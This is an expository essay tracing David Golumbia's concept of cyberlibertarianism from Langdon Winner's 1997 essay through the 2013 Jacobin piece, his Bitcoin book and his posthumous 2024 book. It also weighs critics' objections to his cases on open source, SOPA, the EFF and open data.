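# David Golumbia's concept of cyberlibertarianism, from the 2013 Jacobin essay to his criticism of AI

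## Where the word came from: Langdon Winner's 1997 essay and Golumbia's early work

Critics use the word "cyberlibertarianism" for a family of political beliefs about digital technology, mainly that democratic governments cannot or should not regulate it. The American scholar David Golumbia (1963–2023) built his later work around the word. He studied English at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in financial software on Wall Street during the first internet boom, and took his first academic post, at the University of Virginia, in 2003, as he told Melissa Dinsman in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Digital in the Humanities*. He joined Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010, according to the university's *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023). De Boever's *In Memoriam* describes Golumbia's short book on Bitcoin (2016) as a first sketch of *Cyberlibertarianism*,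 published posthumously in 2024.

Golumbia was puzzled that people with egalitarian commitments were backing digital causes such as open source software and "internet freedom" in language he thought came from the right. Few of them would have called themselves libertarians. The word "cyberlibertarianism", which he found in a 1997 essay by the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner, let him name the ideas separately from the party loyalties of the people who held them.

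### The political terms

Right-wing libertarians hold that people have near-absolute rights over their bodies and property, and that the state may do little beyond protecting those rights and enforcing contracts. They therefore regard labour law, taxes for welfare and most regulation of business as coercion. The term "right-wing" distinguishes them from an older anarchist tradition that also calls itself libertarian but opposes concentrations of private capital as well as the state.

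By freedom, right-wing libertarians mean negative freedom, the absence of interference, above all by the state. On this view the press is free if no censor stops it, whether or not most people could afford to print anything. Negative freedom is usually contrasted with positive freedom, which concerns what people are able to do and can call for public schools or rules on business. In Jacobin's *Cyberlibertarians’ Digital Deletion of the Left* (2013), Golumbia glossed negative freedom as "roughly, freedom from all governmental regulation" and set beside it "economic freedom", the freedom of capital to act without oversight. Philosophers often use the term more broadly, so that an employer or a monopoly can also interfere with someone's freedom. Golumbia's narrower gloss fits the people he was criticising, who see a rule restraining a telephone company as a loss of freedom but don't see the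 company's hold over its customers that way.

Neoliberalism is the political programme of extending markets and limiting democratic control over business. Golumbia described it to Dinsman as "marketization of everything in the world that was not previously marketized", citing the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a US law that opened academic research to commercial use. Although a neoliberal may want a strong state to set up and police markets, while a consistent libertarian wants a small one, in the 1990s both often asked for the same deregulation. In *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, Streeter (1999) argued that anyone who wanted an alternative to neoliberal communication policy first had to understand why neoliberalism was so popular, and he looked for part of the explanation in the culture of computing.

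Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) rejected the naive version, in which technology develops from within and then "molds society to fit its patterns". He also criticized the opposite view, that only the economic system around a machine counts, because taken literally it implies that "technical things do not matter at all". He argued that people choose their technologies and then have to live with those choices.

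### The manifestos of 1994 and 1996

Esther Dyson, George Gilder, George Keyworth and Alvin Toffler (1994) published *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* in August of that year. Their sponsor was the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank that the Republican politician Newt Gingrich and his associates had created.

They started from Toffler's scheme of three economic "waves", in which the main sources of wealth are first land and farm labour, then machines and massed industrial labour, and finally knowledge. They inferred from the rise of knowledge over physical resources, which they called "the overthrow of matter", that the institutions of the industrial age were due for replacement. In the extracts in Elon University's *Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, they list what people would now have to redefine, with freedom, self-government and property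 near the top. They also forecast that government would become "vastly smaller", perhaps by half or more, as "an inevitable implication" of the move from centralised to dispersed power. They added that a smaller government need not be weak, and they wanted it to overhaul the policies that were slowing the growth of cyberspace. This position was closer to neoliberalism than to strict libertarianism.

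John Perry Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" became the better-known statement of the outlook. Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, wrote it at Davos in February 1996 in anger at the new US Telecommunications Act. He addressed governments as foreign powers, told them that cyberspace lay outside their borders and had grown naturally, and declared "our virtual selves immune to your sovereignty", a line that the blogger Duggan quotes in *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*. His appeal to nature ignored how much of the early internet the US government had paid for. Dyson and colleagues wanted Washington to adopt a different policy, but Barlow denied that it had any standing to adopt one, and Golumbia later put that denial at the centre of his narrowest definition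 of cyberlibertarianism.

Not every opponent of censorship agreed with Barlow. In March 1996 Pit Schultz (1996) posted a polemic to the nettime mailing list that accused Barlow of "ideological hysteria", though its author also thought the net deserved the lighter legal controls that apply to print. In *Their Own Worst Enemies*, Virginia Postrel (1997), then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objected instead to what she called "new-newism", the habit of defending a free cyberspace on the ground that nothing like it had existed before. She pointed out that anyone who argues this way concedes that every older regulation was wise in its day. A writer could therefore want free markets online without claiming a historic break. The people Winner criticized combined the two positions, and so does his definition.

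Boyle (2000), in *Foucault in Cyberspace*, told a law symposium at Yale that libertarian arguments were the "default set of political assumptions" on the internet. He thought the network itself helped make them attractive, because it had formed in a fairly decentralised way and resembled the libertarian picture of a good society.

### Winner's essay

Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, attacked the romantic view of the personal computer as a "social panacea". In "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community" (1997), he named the outlook cyberlibertarianism and defined it as "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" combined with "radical, right-wing libertarian ideas" about what freedom, social life, economics and politics properly are. A person needs both to count as a cyberlibertarian, so a love of chat rooms or a belief in free markets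 is not enough by itself.

Determinism connects the two. In a passage that Duggan reproduces, Winner wrote that for the cyberlibertarians "the dynamism of digital technology is our true destiny", and that nobody has time to stop and ask for a say in it. In their view, those who adapt quickly become the champions of the coming age and the rest are left behind. Winner quoted Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*: "Technology is rapidly accelerating and you have to keep up." Someone who accepts this will see inherited institutions as barriers to a process that will happen anyway, and will think that removing them needs no political defence.

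Duggan's outline of the essay has three further themes. The cyberlibertarians were radical individualists, and the Magna Carta cited the novelist Ayn Rand with approval. They followed the free-market economics of Milton Friedman and the Chicago school. They also promised that the result would be a rich community life. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, predicted that digital technology would "flatten organizations, globalize society, decentralize control, and help harmonize people". Winner's "myths" include the promise that unrestrained individualism and deregulated markets would produce this harmony, and it is hard to see how they could. The hope was an old one, and Winner (2005), in *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship*, traced American euphoria about technology and democracy back to the founding of the republic.

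Winner's essay is strongest on power. Fernhout (2010), in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, quotes a long passage in which Winner asks who will gain from the new technology, who will lose, whether the promised democratisation will reach everyone or "just those who own the latest equipment", and "who gets to decide". Winner complains that the cyberlibertarians showed little concern about these questions.

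Winner then examined one case from the Magna Carta, which says that "Government does not own cyberspace, the people do". By this it meant private ownership by large communications firms, though a reader might take it as a claim for a commons with shared rights and duties. The Magna Carta praised competition but opposed any policy that would make cable and telephone companies compete with each other, and it called obstructing collaboration between the two industries "socially elitist". Winner argued that cyberlibertarians confuse "freedom seeking individuals" with "enormous, profit seeking business firms", and so claim for the firms the rights that people grant to individuals.

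Moore (1995) had made the same charge in *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, a critique of the manifesto published two years before Winner's essay. Winner could also point to Turner Broadcasting joining Time Warner and ABC joining Disney while the prophets of the electronic age predicted that large centralised structures would collapse.

He placed all this on the political right for two reasons. The first was its individualism, enthusiasm for markets, disdain for government and trust in business. The second was its association with conservative politicians. According to the extract in Fernhout, Gingrich linked the celebration of cyberspace to attempts to repeal the New Deal, the American social reforms of the 1930s. Congress had abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of advice on such questions. In late 1996 Gingrich asked an audience at the Heritage Foundation,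 a conservative think tank, why expert systems and advanced computers could not "replace 80 percent of the legal system". The first reason is stronger, since a politician can adopt an idea that others hold for quite different reasons.

Winner's proposal on community was deliberately modest. He wanted people to weigh communal concerns whenever they took up a new device or made a policy about one, rather than adopt a "cyber-communitarian philosophy" to oppose the cyberlibertarian one. He thought even trivial-looking applications deserved scrutiny, because repeated uses become practices, practices shape relationships, and relationships develop into institutions. Fernhout, who agreed with most of the essay, took its practical advice to be roughly "buy local to promote community" and said he would rather have community centres. Golumbia kept Winner's diagnosis, but his own remedy relied mainly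 on law and on the power of elected governments to refuse a technology.

### Rival names for the same outlook

Winner left for another occasion the question of how computing came to be associated with the far right. He mentioned the electronics industry's Cold War origins and the former hippies of Northern California who had turned libertarian. The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already written about the hippies in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They described a loose alliance of West Coast writers, hackers, capitalists and artists who mixed the counterculture with free-market economics. The radicals and the reactionaries shared a hostility to the state, and a nearly universal faith in technological determinism made the mixture possible.

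Paulina Borsook, a journalist who had written for *Wired*, reached a similar view by observing Silicon Valley closely. In her book *Cyberselfish* (2000), she called the outlook she found there "technolibertarianism". In a passage reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *The libertarian spawning ground of tech bros*, she calls high tech's "dominant libertarian mind-set" less well known than its wealth and, on close inspection, "far less appealing".

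Golumbia drew on all of these writers, and in his 2024 book he explained why he preferred Winner's word. "Californian Ideology" can suggest that the beliefs are confined to California, or even to the Bay Area. "Technolibertarianism" lacks the specifically digital sense of "cyber-". He conceded that readers may think "cyberlibertarianism" covers only declared libertarians.

A difference in substance probably mattered more than these reasons about labels. Barbrook and Cameron described a hybrid of left-wing and right-wing ideas. Winner's definition makes the right-wing ideas part of the concept, so anyone who accepts the whole package accepts them, whatever their other politics. Golumbia's argument about the left depended on this, but a critic would object that a definition alone cannot show that a given activist accepts the whole package.

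Golumbia also changed his account of where the word came from. In Jacobin he wrote that Barbrook, Cameron, Borsook and Winner had all "introduced the term". Later he credited Winner alone with coining it, which is more accurate because the other three had used different words for closely related ideas.

### Computationalism and the 2009 book

Before he adopted Winner's word, Golumbia had given a new meaning to another, "computationalism". In the philosophy of mind, computationalism is the thesis that the mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules, as a computer program does. Golumbia met the idea as a graduate student reading analytic philosophy, much of which, he told Dinsman, "had to do with making computational models of things, especially the brain". In *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), he extended the word to cover the belief that mind, society and politics can be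 reduced to computation. The book begins with Noam Chomsky's linguistics and moves through language and globalisation to politics. Golumbia objected to this belief more than to computers themselves, and he called the epilogue *Computers without Computationalism*.

The University of Virginia (2009) summarised his thesis for the public. He argued that computers are cultural "all the way down", so no part of the supposed revolution escapes the society that produced it, and that in this society computers serve existing power more than they spread or contest it. His reasoning is roughly that an organisation must sort people into categories and numbers before it can compute anything about them. Whatever resists sorting, such as an endangered language or an ambiguous conversation, is left out. States and big companies have the most to gain from sorted records because they already manage large populations.

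Marilyn Lombardi, who reviewed the book for American Scientist (2010), found the chapters against Thomas Friedman's *The World Is Flat* the liveliest. Friedman had praised computing as a leveller that would bring opportunity to the world's poorest workers. Golumbia replied that the same business software gives a transnational company the most detailed "colonial oversight" yet known, and that it makes visible to officials parts of a culture they had never recorded. Lombardi took the critique seriously but thought he overreached, especially where he moved from centralised computing to Nazi concentration camps "on the strength of a single word". She also regretted that he offered no alternative.

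The programmer and critic David Auerbach was much more hostile in *Cultural Illogic*. He complained that Golumbia used "computation" sometimes for rule-based symbolic reasoning and sometimes for any social issue involving a computer. He said Golumbia's ten pages against strategy games such as *Age of Empires*, in which the player treats subjects as a resource, would apply equally to Monopoly or chess. He also objected that Golumbia implied connectionism, the neural-network approach to AI, was politically less suspect than the symbolic approach, although neural networks were already common in the data mining that worried Golumbia.

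That last objection seriously weakens Golumbia's argument. If both styles of computing serve the same corporate ends, the politics cannot lie in the symbolic style. The objection does not refute the simpler claim that large organisations profit most from computing because they own the data and the machines. But Golumbia did not limit himself to that claim. Summing up the book in Jacobin four years later, he still called computational practices "intrinsically hierarchical and shaped by identification with power".

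Golumbia's views on particular technologies hardened, though. Lombardi had wondered whether encryption and peer-to-peer networks might give some relief from corporate surveillance, and Auerbach had noticed, with some surprise, that the 2009 book praised Wikipedia. By 2013 Golumbia counted encryption among the tools whose main benefit was escape from regulation and law enforcement. He also put Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales first in his list of libertarians who were also digital utopians, people who believe that the spread of computers by itself brings freedom and democracy.

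## The 2013 Jacobin essay: why the left should distrust digital utopianism

Golumbia worked out his case against digital utopianism in a 2013 talk, "Cyberlibertarianism: The Extremist Foundations of 'Digital Freedom'". In December of that year he published a shorter, more combative version in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. The talk, which came out in Spanish two years later, contains much of the reasoning he left out of the essay.

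In *Ciberlibertarismo*, Golumbia (2015) used the term "cyberlibertarianism" for beliefs that could be summed up by a slogan like "computerization will set you free." He kept the slogan vague on purpose, because people can hold a belief that nobody has stated clearly. He said that people with these beliefs tend to resist criticism of computers in any part of life and reach for a technical fix before anyone has worked out what the problem is. They also tend to prefer quantitative methods, judge computing by special standards, and put the power and freedom of the individual first.

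Later in the talk he said that in practice cyberlibertarians turn the slogan into almost its opposite, a demand that government regulate nothing about computers. He then refined this, saying that they really promote regulation that maximises economic freedom and concentrates capital, so that Google, Facebook, Cisco and Verizon set the rules and everyone else, including elected governments, stays out of the way.

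A person can hold one of these claims without the others. A socialist might believe that computers will set people free and still want the state to regulate them heavily. Near its end, the essay describes cyberlibertarianism in yet another way, as the belief that social problems are "engineering and software problems". *Le problème de la gauche avec internet* (2014), a largely sympathetic summary on the French blog InternetActu, remarked that Golumbia did not precisely define the people he had in mind.

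### The opening puzzle

Golumbia begins the Jacobin essay by asking why the left became "scattered, nearly toothless in most advanced democracies" while digital technology spread. The technology is widely said to give power to the people, spread information and break up hierarchies. Most people on the left want all of that, so one would expect the technology to have helped them. He offers cyberlibertarianism as part of the answer.

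The puzzle is a fair challenge to utopians who think that computers by themselves bring equality and democracy, because they have to explain why several decades of computers brought so little of either. It is much weaker support for Golumbia's own answer, since two trends can coincide without one causing the other. The left's troubles also started when few people had a computer at home. Hunter, in *The Digital Turn and the Ethical Turn*, a later left-wing essay on free software and democratic theory, describes labour movements foundering in a restructuring of capitalism that had been under way since the third quarter of the twentieth century. Digital utopianism may still have made it harder for the left to recover, but to show that, Golumbia would have had to compare movements or countries that embraced it to different degrees, which he didn't do.

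### Open libertarians and the leftists who side with them

Golumbia's list of openly libertarian utopians begins with Wales and also includes Barlow, the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, and the members of the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose writers call themselves cyberlibertarians. He worried more about leftists who adopt the utopians' assumptions, because socialists already know to argue with open libertarians such as Thiel.

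Golumbia thought the assumptions reach the left through writers who don't sound right-wing. In the talk he named the legal scholars Yochai Benkler and Lawrence Lessig, the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the internet commentator Clay Shirky, among others. They don't cite Ayn Rand or the economist Friedrich Hayek, but he said they often start from libertarian principles without acknowledging them. In the essay he complained that Shirky wanted public bodies to give way to "disruptive" forces such as the music-sharing service Napster. Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* had won praise for heralding an anticapitalist "sharing economy", but Golumbia found the book's economics firmly capitalist.

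Golumbia wrote that leftists who check the politics of nearly everyone they work with stop checking "when computers are involved". He attributed this to a belief that digital technology has changed the world so radically that the old political rules no longer apply. Postrel had attacked the same belief from the libertarian side in 1997.

He also argued that people's sincerity hardly matters. He quoted Jessica Roy, a journalist who had given up technology blogging, on start-up men so convinced that code will save the world that they keep a sexist and racist environment going. Golumbia commented that few of these men probably think of themselves as sexist, and fewer still follow Rand, but that their practice makes this almost irrelevant. If code will save the world, nobody needs to organise, vote or legislate. In his view, a leftist who accepts this has given up most of left-wing politics,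 whatever else they believe.

### Mirowski's Russian dolls

Golumbia borrowed an idea from Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, to explain how people can serve a politics they reject. Mirowski studied the Mont Pèlerin Society, which grew out of a 1947 conference of Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and other free-market thinkers. He compared the movement around it to a set of Russian dolls. The Society is the innermost doll, political foundations and think tanks form the next layers, and single-issue or apparently religious nonprofits are further out. Someone who encounters one layer rarely sees how it connects to the others.

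According to Mirowski, neoliberals, unlike classical liberals, admit that a market society will not arise by itself and that they have to build it through organised political effort. In public, however, they present it as humanity's natural condition. The layers help them because people in the outer ones can push in the same direction for reasons of their own.

Golumbia's American example in Jacobin was the Tea Party, the anti-government protest movement that began in 2009. Its members thought they were fighting government itself. By his account, wealthy backers such as the Koch brothers used the movement's votes and anger to shift debate to the right, weaken enforcement of environmental rules, and pass bills drafted by ALEC, a group that writes model laws for state legislators. Most members may not have wanted much of this.

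He thought cyberlibertarian talk worked in the same way. On the surface it promises openness, freedom and radical democracy, but it makes existing public institutions look "closed" and the movement of corporate capital look like social progress. Volunteers who sincerely want openness and democracy can still contribute to this effect.

He took his fullest example, Wikipedia, from Mirowski and used it in the talk. Wikipedia presents itself as open to any editor, but Mirowski described a strict hierarchy in which higher-ranking editors undo the work of lower-ranking ones. Jimmy Wales has said he got the idea for Wikipedia from Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", in which scattered individuals know little but a market can combine what they know. Google needed people to sort through the web's rubbish to make its search results useful. Wikipedia's volunteers did this for nothing, and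 their rule of citing outside sources happened to suit Google's ranking method. The volunteers could believe they were working for humanity while Google strengthened its position as the main gateway to information.

The facts about Google are revealing, but they do not make Wikipedia a neoliberal project. The ideas Wales took from Hayek are evidence of his own views, and an editor does not need them to correct an article on beetles. Google also gained without taking anything from readers, who got a free encyclopedia.

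A more general difficulty with the model is that people in the outer dolls need not know or share the aims of the core. Their denials are therefore not evidence against it, and the case has to rest on other evidence, such as money, staff or instructions. In the Tea Party example, Golumbia could point to backers and to an organisation that drafts bills. For digital activism, he pointed mostly to similar ideas and to companies that benefited. This could support the weaker claim that the activism helps business whether or not anyone planned it, but he would then have to show in each case that it helps business more than it helps anyone else.

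In the talk he added a version of the model that needs no hidden core, because the change happens within one person's life. Many anti-corporate hackers are in their teens and twenties and do not yet have to earn a living. Technology companies hold hackathons and recruit people who became famous for breaking into systems. Golumbia suspected that most of the hackers drift into well-paid jobs as they get older and still tell themselves they are changing the world, though by this they now mean innovation and efficiency rather than equality. He had no figures for this, but it is more plausible than a chain of influence from Mont Pèlerin, and a researcher could test it by following people's careers.

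### "Free", "open", "innovation" and "efficiency"

Golumbia thought shared vocabulary held the alliance together. Leftists and business people use the same words but understand them differently, so they don't notice that they disagree.

Golumbia wrote in Jacobin that "free" and "open" work as labels. Once one side of a dispute has the label, people on both the left and the right assume that it is the attractive side and stop asking what it would do. "Innovation" and "efficiency", he argued, have a double meaning. People on the left vaguely associate them with a political vanguard, while people on the right take them to mean that they can keep accumulating wealth and power. For example, when Sebastian Thrun, an entrepreneur in online courses, or the business theorist Clayton Christensen called for innovation in higher education, teachers heard a call for creative work in the classroom, while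 investors heard that they would be able to sell products to universities and tap their revenue.

"Internet freedom" is the clearest example of the problem. Michael Gurstein, a researcher and activist whom Golumbia quoted, said that campaigners at a 2012 United Nations forum in Baku had given diplomatic cover to an American strategy of dominating and spying on the network. A separate group, the Internet Freedom Coalition, was a right-wing membership organisation that saw taxes, regulations and any United Nations role in managing the internet as the threats to internet freedom. A leftist could easily support something called "internet freedom" without knowing this.

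In the talk he found the same slippage in academic writing. In *Coding Freedom*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman linked hackers' ethics to a liberalism that protects property and civil liberties, promotes tolerance and limited government, and is committed to equal opportunity. Golumbia compared this with Hayek's account of himself as a classical liberal and found the two nearly identical. He had a point that Coleman's list omits representative government and any equality beyond opportunity. But many kinds of liberals have defended tolerance and civil liberties, including many who support a large welfare state, so the overlap doesn't make Coleman's hackers followers of Hayek.

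His angriest example was Andrew Auernheimer, a hacker known as Weev, whom a federal judge sentenced in March 2013 after he obtained more than 100,000 email addresses from AT&T. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The philosopher Peter Ludlow compared Weev to Socrates in *The New York Times*. Golumbia noted that Weev's speech outside the courthouse complained that federal agencies were holding back drones, medical treatments and radioactive laptop batteries. He observed that think tanks say such things every day without being prosecuted. He considered Weev's opinions fascist, and was more disturbed that academics and activists on the left defended Weev. People can oppose a harsh computer-crime law without admiring the defendant, but Ludlow's comparison went well beyond opposing the law.

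### The cases

Golumbia used open source software to show how an idea with business origins can become a left-wing cause. Richard Stallman's free software movement wanted users to be able to run, study, change and share programs. Eric Raymond, a libertarian, and the programmer Bruce Perens later started open source with support from O'Reilly, and Golumbia called it a deliberate commercialisation of Stallman's idea. Activists outside software then took up "open source" as a political ideal, while large companies used the code and saved on licence fees.

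Hunter confirms that open source advocates played down Stallman's emphasis on freedom and talked about innovation and openness to appeal to business. But he also finds libertarian individualism in the early free software movement, and reports that many developers now think the difference between "free software" and "open source" hardly matters. Golumbia was right that the left had not looked closely at where open source came from, but its origin does not determine what a city government or a trade union can do with it now.

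Golumbia's main example of cyberlibertarian power was the defeat of two bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. They would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new tools against websites they suspected of piracy. Congress shelved both bills after Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest on 18 January 2012. Golumbia wrote that Google had supported and "even coordinated" the opposition. In his view, a campaign that looked anti-corporate had served one group of companies against another.

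Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, had studied this campaign a few months earlier. They collected 9,757 online stories from September 2010 to January 2012, mapped the links between them, and interviewed some participants. They found that technology news sites and independent organisations carried the debate for more than a year. Google, Mozilla, Reddit and Wikipedia joined in a second stage that began building in mid-November 2011, and millions of individuals followed in the week of the blackout. One Reddit user started a boycott that made the web company Go Daddy drop its support for the bills within days. Between 18 and 19 January, the number of declared opponents in Congress rose from 31 to 101.

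If this timeline is right, Google did not start the campaign, although it may have coordinated much of it near the end. The method could not settle whether it did, because links between web pages do not show private meetings or lobbying. Benkler and colleagues preferred to see the campaign as a new kind of democratic participation, but they admitted that Google's role pointed to a risk of manipulation and that the result might not apply to other issues. Benkler was also one of the writers Golumbia attacked, and had his own argument to defend.

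The study also reports that Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills, so some large companies were going to gain whatever Congress did. Google's gain therefore cannot show that the protesters were wrong. That depends on whether the bills would have harmed the public, for example by blocking lawful speech, and Golumbia did not examine what was in them. His account of the coalition was better supported. Tea Party groups and libertarians joined traditional liberals, which is the convergence he had described, and they did not need to agree on what government is for.

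Golumbia accused the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) of passing for a left-wing body without stating its principles. He contrasted it with the American Civil Liberties Union, which argues from established readings of the First Amendment. By his count, six of the EFF's eleven directors were open libertarians, entrepreneurs or corporate executives. He also reported that another campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had listed the EFF in 2011 among organisations that Google was paying to lobby or consult for it. He noted that the EFF rejected that description.

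EPIC made the accusation in a dispute over settlement money from a lawsuit about the privacy of Buzz, Google's short-lived social network. Part of the money was to go to organisations working on privacy. EPIC was not on the proposed list and objected that the lawyers who drew it up favoured groups that Google was paying. In *Hibnick v. Google Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2011), the judge found the list adequate with a few changes. He gave the EFF $1 million, the largest award, and added EPIC for $500,000. He did not rule on whether Google had paid anyone to lobby.

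The accusation therefore came from a rival for the same funds, and no court tested it. The same order gave $700,000 to the ACLU, Golumbia's model of a principled organisation, and $500,000 to the Harvard centre that produced the SOPA study. Evidently we can infer little about an organisation's politics from its receiving money from a Google settlement. Golumbia's complaint about unstated principles is better and does not depend on the money. He returned to the EFF in his 2024 book, *Cyberlibertarianism*, and Publishers Weekly counted that discussion among the book's most persuasive parts.

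Golumbia also criticised Code for America, a nonprofit that recruited skilled programmers to work on community and government projects, though he did not question their motives. He objected that it never asked them to think about what government is for, that companies helped fund it, and that it ran "incubator" and "accelerator" programmes for start-ups that make money from public data. In his view, private citizens were revising government outside democratic structures, and businesses were benefiting. He mentioned Zillow, a property-listing company that draws heavily on public records, as the best-known firm to profit from open data. But he named no project in which the programmers had overridden an elected body, and a city council that invites them in has made a democratic decision. His point about who profits is stronger, because the public collected the data and the companies got it free.

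Golumbia gave Carl Malamud, an advocate of open government, as an example of someone the left took for an ally without asking about his principles. Malamud had put online the financial reports that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Golumbia argued that investors and traders had been the main users, so the release had "arguably" served corporate interests more than any left-wing cause. This is his weakest case, because New Deal laws require companies to disclose their finances to investors, and publishing the filings widely helps those laws work. Journalists and trade unions can read them too, even if traders read them more.

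### Political ends before technical means

Golumbia asked the left to decide what it wants, and how to get it, before discussing which tools to use, though he said computers could be useful to it. "Movements that claim to escape politics never do," he wrote in Jacobin, and he argued that the existing powers easily absorb them. His advice is sound even where his cases fail. For example, a group that wants affordable housing can first decide whether to pursue rent control or public building, and then ask whether a property database would help. If it starts with the database, it may end up improving a commercial service like Zillow instead of making housing more affordable.

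The libertarian reply, Reason's *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*, accepted much of Golumbia's description, including that leftists and libertarians make odd partners online, but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the left wants a central authority to manage people's choices, so a technology that decentralises power was never going to help it. It cited 3D-printed guns, online gambling, a currency outside government control, and the rise of the libertarian politician Ron Paul, and called all of this "inherent" in the digital revolution. But these are all things that libertarians like. In 2013 one could as easily have cited the National Security Agency's mass surveillance or Google's share of the search market, neither of which looks decentralised.

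Reason also objected, more sharply, that libertarians believe in spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without a planner, which is the opposite of treating society as an engineering problem. Golumbia had a partial answer in the talk, where he followed Mirowski in saying that neoliberals plan carefully for the markets they call spontaneous. This addresses neoliberal strategists, but it does not explain why an engineer who wants to redesign the city and a libertarian who wants to leave it alone should count as sharing an ideology.

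Readers on the left were divided. The Digital Labor Working Group at the City University of New York recommended the essay as "a good screed" in *What I’ll Be Reading When the Digital Labor Day is Done*, and welcomed a critic of hacker politics whose position was not funded by venture capital. People who worked in software were less sure. When Alex Payne shared the essay on a mailing list about philosophy and software, calling it provocative, Peat Bakke replied that it was full of name-dropping and "cherry picked assertions". Bakke said that anyone who had talked with the EFF or Code for America about their aims would find its claims hard to believe, and that internet utopians held a wide range of political views.

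Golumbia could have accepted the last point, since his whole complaint was that people with different politics shared the same utopianism. Hunter, who cites Golumbia's 2013 work, later explained that mixture without the image of Russian dolls. Free software developers, he writes, often combine left-liberal commitments to social justice with "a neoliberal faith in decentralized, autonomous activity". He compares them with liberal philosophers who treat democracy as an ethical ideal of reasoned persuasion and pay little attention to who holds power. People who think of democracy this way can easily mistake an open network for a democratic one without anyone at the centre deceiving them.

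## From essay to book: how the definition changed and what critics said

Golumbia redefined cyberlibertarianism in 2016 and again in his last book. Over time he put less weight on what people hope computers will do and more on what they think governments may do about computers.

### Bitcoin and the 2016 definitions

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Software running on many computers keeps the ledger and issues new coins on a predictable schedule. One coin cost about $13 at the end of 2012 and briefly more than $1,200 a year later. In *The Politics of Bitcoin*, Golumbia (2016) focused on the claims of its new admirers, who said that the US Federal Reserve steals value from ordinary people, that inflation is a plot, and that the monetary system is about to collapse. He traced these ideas to far-right groups such as the John Birch Society and thought many of the people repeating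 them did not know where they came from.

Golumbia gave cyberlibertarianism a limited and an expansive definition. In its "most basic and limited form", it is the principle that "governments should not regulate the internet", wording he took from Jeremy Malcolm, a policy analyst at the EFF. At its most expansive, it is the belief that freedom will "emerge inherently" from the growth of digital technology, and that any attempt to regulate that growth must therefore be opposed to freedom.

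The "so that" in the expansive version is justified only if the sole way government can promote freedom is by not interfering. Someone who rejects that premise can expect computers to make people freer and still want the state to pay for broadband or break up a monopoly. Golumbia saw that the argument needed this premise, and thought cyberlibertarians took it from writers like Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private firms to replace the state entirely. They need not have read Rothbard or joined a party, as long as they accept the libertarian meanings of "freedom" and "government" whenever the subject is computers.

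The economist Michael Munger, who had liked Golumbia's 2009 book, called this one "a dumpster fire" in a review for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. He said Golumbia treated an idea's right-wing origin as proof that it always serves right-wing ends, and that by this reasoning Hitler's diet would discredit vegetarians. He also pointed out that the thinkers Golumbia grouped together disagreed about money. Milton Friedman accepted the need for a centrally managed currency, which Bitcoin was supposed to replace.

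Golumbia had written that Bitcoin satisfies needs that "make sense only in the context of right-wing politics". Munger's counterexample was Somalia, where people cannot take banks or enforceable contracts for granted. A Somali trader who wants to move money safely has a need that is neither left-wing nor right-wing. Munger was describing a possible use of Bitcoin there rather than an actual one, but even a possible use counts against Golumbia's claim that the needs Bitcoin satisfies are exclusively right-wing.

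### What the 2024 book added

Golumbia made the narrow definition central to his book, which was published after his death. In an excerpt that the journal *boundary 2* printed before the book came out, he defines cyberlibertarianism "at its narrowest" as the view that digital technology "is or should be" outside the control of democratic governments.

The change affects who counts as a cyberlibertarian. Cypherpunks, activists who have campaigned since the early 1990s for the widespread use of cryptography, often regard computers as a grave threat to freedom. One who wants encryption kept out of the state's reach for that reason fits the 2024 definition but not the expansive 2016 one, because he doesn't expect freedom to emerge by itself. A social democrat who loves computers and wants them strictly regulated fits neither, although the slogan from the 2013 talk, "computerization will set you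 free", would have described her view well. The word "democratic" also excludes people who are only trying to evade a dictator's censors.

Because of the phrase "is or should be", the definition covers some people who plainly aren't cyberlibertarians. For example, it covers a police chief who believes the technology is beyond oversight, because no law can reach a server abroad, but who regrets this.

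Golumbia himself saw a different problem in that phrase. He wrote that cyberlibertarians alternate between saying that governments *cannot* regulate digital technology and saying that they *must not*, and that these ideas are "in real ways incompatible". If governments cannot regulate the technology, nobody needs to forbid them to. But a person can consistently hold a milder version of both ideas, as many opponents of drug prohibition do when they say that the laws fail and that trying to enforce them does damage. Golumbia's complaint works better against someone who switches to "must not" when shown that a law has worked and to "cannot" when shown that a law would be good.

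He then went further, arguing that calling cyberlibertarianism a "belief system" gave it too much credit, and that it had grown into a set of tropes and rhetorical strategies that stop people from asking who benefits from a policy. He had attacked the labels "free" and "open" in Jacobin, and now he added "digital rights". He said the term originally meant that copyright should work differently on computers, although it sounds like human rights in a digital setting. He wrote that people who think they are arguing about copyright are also settling whether citizens may govern technology at all.

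Golumbia used "cyberlibertarianism" for both a belief and a rhetorical habit, and he didn't always say which he meant. To find out whether someone holds the belief, one can read their work or ask them. The habit can spread among people who don't hold the belief, and the evidence for it would be its effect on public debate.

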